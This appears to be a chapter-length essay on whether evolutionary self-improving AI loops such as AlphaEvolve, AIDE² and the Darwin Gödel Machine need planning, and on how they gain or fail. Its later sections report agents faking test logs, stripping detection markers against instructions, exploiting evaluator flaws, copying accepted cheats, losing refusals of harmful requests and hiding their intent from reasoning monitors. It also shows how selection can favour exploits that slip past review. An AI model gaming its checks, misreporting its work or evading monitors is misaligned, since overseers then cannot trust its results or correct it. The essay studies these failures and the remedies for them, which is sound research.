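AIDE²'s outer loop keeps or rejects an agent based only on its grade, although the model that wrote the agent may have planned several steps ahead. There is an old argument that such a loop doesn't need that planning.

### The argument from evolution

The argument has three premises:

1. Improvements accumulate wherever there is variation, selection and inheritance.
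2. Biological evolution shows that such a process can produce very complex designs without looking ahead.
3. Programs can vary AI systems and score the results automatically.

If all three hold, AI systems could improve a great deal without anyone or anything planning the improvements.

Accumulating small improvements can greatly shorten a search. Guessing the whole code of a ten-digit combination lock can take up to 10 billion attempts. If the lock also displays how many digits are right, someone can change one digit at a time and keep every change that raises the count. This takes at most 90 changes and requires no idea of the final code.

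The lock is an easy case because partial success earns credit, and a correct digit stays correct whatever the other digits are. Real problems may lack either feature. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It excelled on problems with a smooth score, where a slightly better construction scored slightly higher, and sometimes struggled on others. The third premise is therefore only partly true. A program can score almost any AI system somehow, but if the score stays at zero until everything works, selection has no partial improvements to accumulate.

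### When two changes only help together

The first premise also has a gap. In a made-up example, a loop edits the settings of a program that trains a small model for one hour. Using more examples per update (a larger batch) makes each update more reliable but leaves time for fewer updates. A higher learning rate makes each update bigger, which can destabilize training if the updates are unreliable.

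| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 60 |
| Larger batches only | 57 |
| Higher learning rate only | 55 |
| Both changes | 68 |

A loop that makes one change at a time and accepts only improvements stays at 60, however many trials it runs. The answer requires two changes together, and the loop rejects each one when it tries it alone.

Suppose one edit in 100 makes each of these changes. Making both in one edit would take about 10,000 tries. A loop with an archive can keep the version that scored 57 and return to it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with weaker agents. It should find one of the two changes within about 50 edits. If it picks that version as the parent one time in ten, it needs about 1,000 more edits to add the other change. A model that has learned that larger batches often go with a higher learning rate might make both changes in its first edit.

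An archive can solve this problem by keeping low-scoring versions and continuing to search from them, and a model can solve it by using what it already knows. Neither has to predict consequences several steps ahead. Planning becomes more valuable as the number of steps grows, because the archive fills up with low-scoring versions. Most of these are dead ends, and their scores don't show which ones lead to improvements. A planner that could identify the useful ones would avoid most of the search.

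### How many trials evolution had

The second premise is true, but it leaves out how many trials evolution had. By a common estimate, Earth's microbes produce on the order of 10³⁰ new cells a year. Three billion years at that rate would give about 3 × 10³⁹ cells, each with a chance of carrying a new mutation. By comparison, AutoML-Zero may have covered about 10¹³ programs in one experiment, and the Darwin Gödel Machine created 80 agents.

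Evolution may not have needed all 10³⁹ trials, since most of those cells had nothing to do with the lineages that developed eyes or brains. Nobody knows how few would have been enough. Evolution proves that improvement without planning is possible, but it's poor evidence that anyone has the resources for it.

AI loops need far fewer trials because their variations are far from blind. Part of the advantage comes from searching among programs that build an object instead of changing the object piece by piece. Georgiev and colleagues point out that many good mathematical objects have short descriptions as programs, while countless mediocre ones don't. Searching among programs can therefore take thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. The rest of the advantage comes from what the language model learned in training.

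A loop therefore gets some foresight from the model's proposals. More can come from the way parents are chosen, and from the people who set the target, the test and the starting code.

### What AlphaEvolve loses without each part

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to measure what each contributed. They tested each removal on the search for faster matrix multiplication and, for two of the parts, also on the kissing number problem, which involves finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

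| Part removed | What the system did instead | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Every prompt showed the same starting program | Both problems |
| Context | Prompts left out the background on the problem | Both problems |
| Stronger models | One small model wrote all the edits | Matrix problem |
| Whole-file editing | The system could change only the loss function | Matrix problem |

Every reduced version did worse than the full system. Novikov and colleagues call each difference significant, but they present the results only as curves averaged over three runs, so the effects are hard to compare.

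The version without evolution is the best test of the first premise. It had the same models and could still pick its best program at the end, but it couldn't build on earlier programs. Inheritance evidently matters on these problems. The program that found the 48-multiplication method shows why, because it took 15 successive mutations to produce.

The small-model version shows that the quality of the proposals also matters. It can't show whether planning matters, because a small model has both less knowledge and less foresight.

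Extra trials can make up for weaker proposals, but only up to a point. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on an inequality from analysis with a strong model and with one that cost about 15 times less for input text and 30 times less for output. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record for much less money, a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions.

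For most problems in the same experiments, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a construction instead of programs that build one directly. Each search program started from the best construction so far and had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. Selection tended to favor programs that searched broadly early in a run and programs that made fine adjustments later. A mathematician might choose that order on purpose, but here it emerged without a plan, because each kind of program earned the best score at its own stage.

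### Simple searches that do about as well

If careful parent selection supplied much of the foresight, removing it should worsen the results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this with two simple methods, neither of which favors high-scoring programs as parents. Independent sampling asks a model for many programs and returns the best. Sequential sampling works in rounds, and each new prompt includes a random selection of earlier programs that ran without crashing.

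| Tasks | Rival system | Independent sampling did as well or better | Sequential sampling did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 Kaggle competitions | AIDE | 2 | 6 |
| 10 programming-contest problems | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |

The methods for choosing parents added little or nothing on these tasks at these budgets. The mathematical tests had a budget of $20 per problem, and ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each, so a difference of one or two problems could be luck.

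These results seem to conflict with AlphaEvolve's, where removing evolution made the results worse. The kissing number problem in 11 dimensions suggests an explanation. Both simple methods found arrangements of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, while AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert guidance. Independent sampling works well when a single proposal can reach a good answer, but a record that takes many successive improvements requires proposals that build on earlier ones. A $20 search may end before building on earlier proposals makes a difference.

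### What people decide in advance

Gideoni and colleagues found that how people pose a problem can matter more than how a system searches. One problem was an inequality about how far a function and its frequency spectrum can both be concentrated. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods matched that result. The researchers then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and make it easier to optimize. With this version, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

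Hints in the prompt also affect the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square suggests where large circles might go and which software to use. The system reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that just stated the problem. When two systems are compared, a difference in their results can therefore come from the human advice in their prompts rather than from the systems themselves.

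AlphaEvolve's successes depended on people in a similar way. External mathematicians suggested most of the open problems and advised on formulating them. For some matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program. They describe people as defining "What?" and AlphaEvolve as working out "How?".

None of this requires planning inside the loop. But someone who picks a target that yields to small steps, writes a test that rewards partial progress and supplies sensible starting code has already planned ahead. Biological evolution had no such help. The argument from evolution therefore supports the claim that these loops can work without internal planning much better than the claim that they can work without any planning.

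### Where the trials go

Final scores don't show how efficiently a loop reached them. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined the full records of 121 runs, a collection they call EvoTrace. The runs used GEPA, EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve. Each run consisted of 100 rounds on one of six mathematical tasks or ten programming-contest problems.

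The winning program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Most of the other programs were on branches that contributed nothing to the winner.

The loops also kept restoring code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted, usually about five rounds earlier. This share rose over the run in 118 of the 121 cases. Some of this is harmless, since restoring a line can repair a bad deletion and some lines are trivial. But much of it looks like forgetting, because the model sees a parent program and a few others but usually not what the parent's ancestors tried and dropped. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing it the history of deletions, which would improve its memory rather than its planning.

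Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the later progress came from adjusting numbers alone. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, had a model identify the adjustable numbers in each, and tuned them with 24 trials of Bayesian optimization, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far to predict which untested values look promising. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. In 15 cases they compared the tuned program with the final result of the whole run, and it matched or beat that result in 13. In the most extreme case, evolution had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

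The comparison covers only mathematical tasks, and the tuner started from programs that evolution had already found, so it doesn't show that tuning could replace the whole loop. But it does show that a language model can be a wasteful way to adjust numbers once a program's structure is right, since the tuner did this better while forecasting only one trial ahead.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, found much the same with Karpathy's autoresearch. They gave nine methods 24 hours each on one chip. Some could change only 14 settings, such as learning rates and the number of layers, while others could rewrite any of the training code. The starting script scored about 0.991, and lower scores are better.

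| Method | What it could change | Average best score | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
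| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

TPE and CMA-ES are classical tuning methods with no built-in knowledge of language models. CMA-ES is itself evolutionary. It samples each new group of settings at random around the best region so far and learns from the results which settings tend to work well together. Both methods clearly beat the agent that could adjust only the settings, and that agent barely improved on the starting script. With only three runs per method, the gap between TPE and the Opus agent with full access to the code is far too small to be meaningful. Stronger models have appeared since these runs.

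Keeping track of past results again seems to have been the weak point. Two other methods that used a language model to tune settings ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, about as often as random choice, although the model could see every earlier failure. In Centaur, CMA-ES keeps track of the results instead. On 30% of trials, Centaur shows the language model what CMA-ES has learned and lets the model propose different settings. Centaur's success suggests that a language model's knowledge is useful in a search, but that the model shouldn't also have to keep track of the results.

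### Does it help to write down predictions?

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested whether an AI agent benefits from stating a hypothesis and predicting a result before it runs an experiment, as scientists often do. The agent's task was to write an algorithm that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. In the full version, the agent wrote a hypothesis and a predicted range for the score, changed its code, ran the test and then explained any difference between the prediction and the result. Other versions left out one or more of these steps.

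All versions used GLM-4.7, an open model, and each had ten runs. As a control, Smith collected about 200 programs from agents that each worked once, with no earlier attempts to learn from, and calculated how good the best of 15 would be on average.

| Version | Average best score after 15 rounds |
|---|---|
| Minimal prompt: the problem, the test and the last attempt | 0.890 |
| Loop with none of the scientific steps | 0.846 |
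| Best of 15 independent programs | 0.846 |
| All steps except predictions | 0.843 |
| All steps | 0.794 |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent sampling. The full version did worse than sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. In the versions where the agent predicted scores, the real score fell inside the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time and was usually lower than the agent had expected. The predictions didn't get better during a run.

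The minimal loop had mostly improved at the practice test, and it lost its lead on a held-out test with real genetic data. Its best program scored 0.874 there, compared with 0.876 for the best independent program and 0.877 for the best from the full version.

Smith concludes that such agents sample and recombine what they learned in training rather than reason beyond it. An experiment with one task and one mid-range model can't establish that. It also didn't compare planning with no planning, because the agent with the minimal prompt was free to think ahead before it wrote its code. The experiment shows that making this agent fill in a form about its plans cost a lot without improving its results.

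Smith's own diagnosis helped the search far more. Early on, 49 runs in a row had produced no accepted improvement. Smith found that the artificial test data were a poor guide to real performance, and that a fault was deleting the detailed results before the agent could read them. After Smith fixed both problems and rewrote the prompt, the next 11 experiments produced two large gains.

### When trials are expensive

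Most of these searches could afford to waste trials because a test took seconds or minutes. At the 100 compute-hours that AlphaEvolve can spend on one candidate, 1,000 candidates take

1,000 × 100 = 100,000 compute-hours

which 1,000 machines could finish in about four days. Now suppose that testing a candidate means training a large model, at 10 million chip-hours each. The same search would take 10 billion chip-hours, or more than 11 years on 100,000 chips. A cluster of that size could test about 88 candidates a year, barely more than the Darwin Gödel Machine got through in two weeks.

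Running tests in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of model calls needed. When Georgiev and colleagues raised the number of parallel processes from 2 to 20, AlphaEvolve beat the published record much sooner but used more model calls in total.

Expensive tests can also make a stronger model worth its higher price. Suppose a strong model costs $0.30 per proposal and needs 1,000 proposals, while a weaker one costs $0.01 and needs 2,000. If each proposal is tested once, the strong model is cheaper overall when a test costs more than $0.28.

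| Cost of each test | Total with the strong model | Total with the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $310 | $40 |
| $100 | $100,300 | $200,020 |

Thinking hard about each candidate before testing it is worthwhile when tests are expensive, because testing then takes almost all of the budget. If tests are cheap, using a weaker model and running more trials is better value.

One way to save compute is to test ideas on small models and scale up only the best, as the search that found Lion did. Another is to choose experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much compute good choices save in a benchmark called *TasteVal*. The model under test reads a research problem and describes experiments. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out and reports back. Each attempt has 40 hours on one chip and runs one experiment at a time. The eight tasks include selecting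 training data and fine-tuning models.

Twenty-four human experts worked on the same tasks through the same coding agent, at least two on each, and the best attempt on each task became the standard of comparison. A model's score is

compute multiplier = hours the expert needs to reach a result / hours the model needs to reach the same result

If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it chose experiments better than the best human attempts. OpenAI's older model o1 scored 0.07, meaning the experts needed only about 7% of its compute to match its final result. After its first working solution, o1 typically just varied the settings. If better choices saved as much in the AlphaEvolve example, 100,000 compute-hours would fall to about 7,000.

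The real saving in another search could be quite different, because TasteVal's tasks fit on one chip and have quick, reliable tests. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but it fits the other evidence that part of these loops' success comes from a good test supplied by people.

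TasteVal doesn't separate three possible sources of a high multiplier: knowledge of what usually works, predicting the next result, and planning several experiments ahead. Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction on its own. They asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. Predicting no change in the score gave an average error of 0.61, where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Random variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half the gap between these two errors, so they can rule out some bad experiments without running them, but they still need to run most of the others.

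More thinking may help as well. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments instead of waiting for results. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early, much as Smith had required of GLM-4.7. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty range includes no gain. The two results may differ because Opus 5.0 is a much stronger model and chose to make the predictions.

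So far, the good choices have not involved new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and none contained a component missing from the published literature. The better ones mostly combined known methods in new ways. The human experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so matching them within 40 hours did not require inventing anything.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Measuring the noise can't raise the score itself and only helps by improving later decisions. A loop that keeps candidates only for their scores doesn't reward such an experiment, so people have to build repeat tests into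 the evaluator.

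## When the loop improves the score and not the system

Repeating tests protects a loop against noise, which favors different candidates at random. A flaw in the evaluator does more damage because it favors the same kind of candidate every time. Selection can then produce reward hacking, in which a candidate scores higher without doing the work the score is meant to measure, even if no candidate is trying to cheat.

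### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose a loop holds 1,000 programs. Of these, 999 solve half of the test tasks and score 50. The last one solves none, but it happens to trigger a fault in the evaluator that gives it a score of 100. In each generation, the loop copies programs in proportion to their scores, so the last program leaves twice as many copies as each of the others.

| Generation | Share of programs with the exploit | Average score | Tasks really solved |
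|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50.1 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 51.6 | 48.4% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 75.3 | 24.7% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 98.5 | 1.5% |

Someone watching only the average score would see steady progress. A loop that kept only its top scorer would switch to the exploit in a single generation.

A loop that tries many edits is likely to find rare faults as well as rare good ideas. If each edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a particular fault, the chance that 5,000 edits will trigger it at least once is 99.3%.

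### EURISKO's rule that took credit

Lenat's EURISKO gave each of its problem-solving rules a number for its worth, which rose when the rule helped make a valuable discovery. By Lenat's account, one new rule quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. When he examined it, he found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the rules could change EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small core of code where the rules could not modify it.

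### The Darwin Gödel Machine's false test records

While working on a task, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could run a project's existing tests to check their code. Sakana AI reports that an agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that every test had passed, without running the tests. The log became part of the text the model read next, so the agent continued as if its code worked.

The benchmark score came from separate hidden tests, so a false log could not raise it directly. Sakana AI counts the false log as reward hacking, but it looks more like an error by the base model than a cheat that selection rewarded.

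The clearer case came when the researchers tried to stop agents from making up tool results. They wrote a new score for how well an agent avoided this and had the system improve that score. The evaluator used special markers in the agent's records to detect made-up results. Many of the new agents addressed the problem. Others removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and one got a perfect score because the evaluator could no longer detect made-up results.

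The researchers noticed because the archive recorded every code change. They acknowledge that preventing such attempts will take more work. As in EURISKO, the evaluator depended on something the candidates could edit.

### The AI CUDA Engineer's withdrawn speedups

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for NVIDIA chips. It scored each kernel by its speed, provided the output passed a correctness check. The company reported that many of the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

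Outside programmers soon tried the published kernels and could not reproduce some of the largest gains. One user measured a roughly threefold slowdown. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the search had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels pass without a real check of their results. The company withdrew the affected claims, strengthened the evaluator and said it would revise its paper.

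### False speedups in AIDE²

The AIDE² run is unusual because false speedups became less common as the agent evolved. Srikanth and colleagues measured them on kernel-writing tasks that the loop had not used. Each agent saw only how fast a kernel ran by itself on a fixed test input. The researchers then put the finished kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured their speed again.

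A kernel counted as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster when run alone but lost over half of that gain, or crashed, during training. The reward-hacking rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for both AIDE₄₇ and Weco's production agent, and 32% for the final agent.

These percentages come from 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, so the change from 55% to 32% is a drop from 21 pairs to 12. That is probably more than chance, but the final agent's lead over the production agent is only three pairs. An agent could also get a lower rate by finding fewer speedups of any kind, without being more honest.

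Srikanth and colleagues do not know which of the accepted changes reduced the false speedups. One possible cause is a reminder, which the final agent adds to every request for code, that the score will depend on private data and that the model should prefer robust solutions.

### Reward hacking and overfitting

Some of AIDE²'s false speedups may come from overfitting rather than reward hacking in the narrow sense, where a candidate gets its score by some means other than doing the task. An overfitted candidate does the task, but its gain depends on the particular test cases. For example, a kernel tuned to one input can be fast on that input and slow on others.

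Researchers often measure reward hacking and overfitting together. *SpecBench* (2026) labels an edit as reward hacking when it improves a public score without improving a private one, and acknowledges that for programming-contest problems this amounts to overfitting the public test cases.

New test cases expose overfitting but may not expose an exploit, because a kernel that gets past a faulty correctness check will probably get past it on new inputs too. Catching the exploit requires a different kind of test, such as using the kernel in a real training program.

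Pelleriti and colleagues measured overfitting in EvoTrace, their collection of search records. For 30 runs on programming-contest problems, they took the programs with the best public scores and tested them on the contest's private cases.

| System | Runs | Both scores rose | Public rose, private fell | Private did not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
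| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 30 | 9 | 9 | 12 |

Fewer than a third of the runs made a gain that held up on the private cases. Six of the nine losses were between 1 and 69 points on the contest's rating scale, but the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

There are too few runs to rank the systems, and Pelleriti and colleagues found that the problem was a better predictor of overfitting than the system was. The programs had limited access to the evaluator, so overfitting is a more likely explanation than tampering.

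### Safety behavior that nobody scores

Selection can also weaken a behavior that the score doesn't measure. For example, a coding agent may start by refusing requests to write malware. If the benchmark contains no such requests, an edit that weakens these refusals won't lower the agent's score, and it may raise the score if the agent also sometimes refuses legitimate work.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that small losses could compound. An agent that lost 1% of its safe behavior in each generation would keep only about 60% of it after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰), though no single step would look alarming.

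In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested two coding agents on requests for harmful code before and after the agents changed themselves. Over three rounds, one agent collected written strategies from its past work. The other went through 20 rounds of search over workflows, the sequences of steps in which an agent calls its model.

| What changed | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) | Harmful requests fulfilled before (%) | Harmful requests fulfilled after (%) |
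|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4 | 54.4 | 0.6 | 20.6 |
| Workflow | 36.3 | 5.6 | 54.4 | 83.1 |

The workflow search is closer to an evolutionary loop, because it kept changes that raised the score on ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow wrote three answers and combined them into one. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one.

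The damage can also be sudden. In a customer service simulation, an agent's behavior stayed stable for about 50 rounds. It then gave an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

Training a model on its own output can have a similar effect. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), models from three families refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at first and about 70% to 75% after 500 steps. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps, after which the refusal rate leveled off. The assumption of a constant loss per generation therefore fits these models poorly.

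*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe even when they learned only from experience with harmless tasks. Adding examples of refusals helped, but the agents then refused too many harmless requests.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could change their own instructions, memory or tools with copies that could not. The evolved assistants completed more tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%, but also failed more safety tests. Across all 3,435 candidate tests, they failed 32.2% and the unchanged copies failed 24.3%. This gap may overstate the effect, because the researchers kept revising the tests to find ones that only the evolved assistants would fail. The tests selected this way exaggerate the effect, with the evolved assistants failing 43.9% and the unchanged copies none.

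These results are a reason not to assume that an agent will keep its safety behavior as it changes itself. They are weaker evidence about how quickly the Darwin Gödel Machine or its successors would lose that behavior, because most of the agents studied changed through memory or training rather than selection from an archive.

### Cheating that spreads by example

An exploit can also spread because a model reads about it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested about 20,000 agents across 17 experiments. Vaid gave them programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test, and the instructions forbade the tricks that would pass that test. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

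In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw one in the record cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

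Warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the record already showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than a GPT model.

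Vaid did not test an evolutionary loop, but AlphaEvolve and similar systems also show the model earlier programs with their scores. An exploit in such an archive could spread both because the loop selects it for its high score and because the model imitates it. Giving the exploit a score of zero might not stop it from spreading if the prompt still included its code. It would be safer to remove it from the archive and fix the evaluator.

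### Which remedies work

Scores on held-out tests can expose overfitting, as they did in nine of the 30 EvoTrace runs. AIDE² also used such scores to choose which agents to keep. But a loop that selects candidates by a held-out score can slowly overfit to it too, so the final check needs data that played no part in selection.

A final test that differs in kind from the practice tasks also helps. Anthropic uses this approach for automated AI researchers and removes patterns that would allow a good score without real work. In one task, a model judges whether programs are correct. If harder problems had more incorrect programs, the model could guess from that alone, so Anthropic balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level.

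AlphaEvolve's tiling heuristic could not produce a wrong answer. This ruled out a whole class of exploits, although Google still needed held-out matrix shapes to check for overfitting. The AI CUDA Engineer's kernels performed the calculation themselves, so that system depended on a correctness check. Nobody has an equivalent restriction for an agent that rewrites its own code, because no one can list the acceptable edits in advance.

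Some systems keep the evaluator where the agent can't edit it. Lenat's protected core is an early example. Zhang and colleagues kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and parent selection outside the agent's code, and the tampering they found involved markers the agent could edit. AIDE² had a similar gap. One rewrite repaired a task's scoring script, and the same access would let a later rewrite weaken it. Protecting the evaluator doesn't fix flaws already in it, though. The AI CUDA Engineer's kernels got past the correctness check without changing it.

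**Review.** People found the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers by reading the code changes, and outside users found the false kernel speedups. But people can't read every candidate in a search that makes thousands, and Srikanth and colleagues found their evolved agents hard to interpret. Automatic reviewers are cheaper than human ones but miss more. Das and colleagues built one that reads a model's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. For agents that had evolved their tools, it caught only 55% of harmful outputs, because the fault was often in the tool's code and didn't show in the reasoning.

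### Is a loop without plans safer?

An evolutionary loop without planning has some advantages. Its selection rule is short enough for people to read and, unlike the imagined paperclip AI, can't accept a lower score now in order to escape control later. People can also stop the loop between rounds, trace a bad edit through the archive and delete everything that came from it.

But harmful behavior doesn't require foresight. EURISKO's rule had no aim. It rose to the top because the scoring rewarded what it did. Selection can also produce concealment that nobody intended. Suppose a population contains 90 obvious exploits and 10 subtle ones, and a review removes 95% of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones. About five of each remain. After a second review with the same removal rates, more than 90% of the remaining exploits are subtle.

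Vaid cites a similar case from training, a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and the monitor's verdict became part of the reward. Under strong optimization, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intent. A loop that uses its reviewer's verdict as a score may therefore make the reviewer less useful.

An exploit in a modern loop may be deliberate rather than found by chance, because the base model can plan even when the loop does not. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes long runs in which Claude Fable, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tried to make an image classifier train faster. All three tried to change what the test measured. Fable did so most persistently and ingeniously, and it seemed to regard some of these changes as illegitimate.

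A loop that does not plan is easier to inspect and stop than an equally capable planner, but the systems it produces are not necessarily safer. The harm they could cause depends more on what people let them do. A bad tile-size rule makes a kernel slow, but a capable agent that has stopped refusing harmful requests can do serious damage even while its benchmark score is rising.

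## Do the gains build on one another?

A loop can keep finding improvements for years without speeding up. Its gains compound, and progress accelerates, if the gain per month rises, either because each round gains more or because the rounds get shorter.

AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time can serve as the first round of an example. After ten rounds, the total depends heavily on how each gain compares with the one before it:

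| Each gain compared with the last | Total cut in training time after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 2.0% |
| The same | 9.6% |
| 10% larger | 14.8% |

Ten successive gains of 1% add up to slightly less than 10%, because each one reduces an already smaller total. If the first gain is 1% and each later gain is half the one before, the combined gain stays below 2% however long the loop runs.

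Now suppose that a round takes six months, each gain is 1%, and faster training also makes each round 1% shorter than the last. Ten rounds then take about 57 months instead of 60. If the rounds kept shrinking at this rate, infinitely many would fit into 50 years. But faster training doesn't shorten the time people spend writing code, testing a new model or deciding what to try next, so the rounds would stop getting shorter long before that.

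### Cheaper training and better improvers

When training takes less compute, a company can use what it saves for more research. A system that is better at finding improvements finds more of them with the same compute. Both effects lead to further improvements, but a 1% saving in training compute contributes very little.

Suppose a search finds a 1% saving, but the easy savings are running out, so the same search would find only 0.9% next time. Putting 1% more compute into it would raise that to about 0.91% at best. To keep finding 1%, the search would have to become 11% more productive every round.

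AlphaEvolve's tiling heuristic and scheduling rule, and most of Meta's evolved kernels, only free up compute, and the amount they free up doesn't grow by itself. ThetaEvolve and Hyperagents produced systems that were better at making improvements, which could make the next gain larger, but neither showed gains that kept growing from one generation to the next.

In their paper on AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes "on the order of months". The search for a tiling rule took only days, but more efficient training can't help AlphaEvolve until Google has trained a new Gemini model to write its edits. A faster search would therefore barely shorten the loop.

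The AlphaEvolve paper also suggests training the next base model on what AlphaEvolve has found, so that the model can reach similar results with less searching. This would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too. SOAR and ThetaEvolve did something similar with much smaller models.

A 1% saving is also small compared with ordinary progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a 1% saving equals about four days of progress.

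### Returns to research

Economists studying AI ask the same question about the whole field. In a 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson framed it in terms of the returns to software research, meaning the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. This number is usually written as r, but the introduction used r for a different quantity, the ratio between successive gains.

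The simplest case is one in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes more research, because the easiest ideas are gone. If r is exactly 1, the extra researchers just make up for the harder work, and doublings arrive at a steady pace. If r is above 1, they come faster and faster. Ignoring any duplicated effort, each doubling takes

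2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

Therefore, r already accounts for the objection that discoveries get harder. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have used up and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Tadepalli also collects several estimates of r. The last column of this table gives the formula's result for each one, assuming the first doubling takes 12 months.

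| Basis of the estimate | r | Range | Length of the fourth doubling (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 18.4 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 10.5 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 8.5 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 7.8 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 4.5 |

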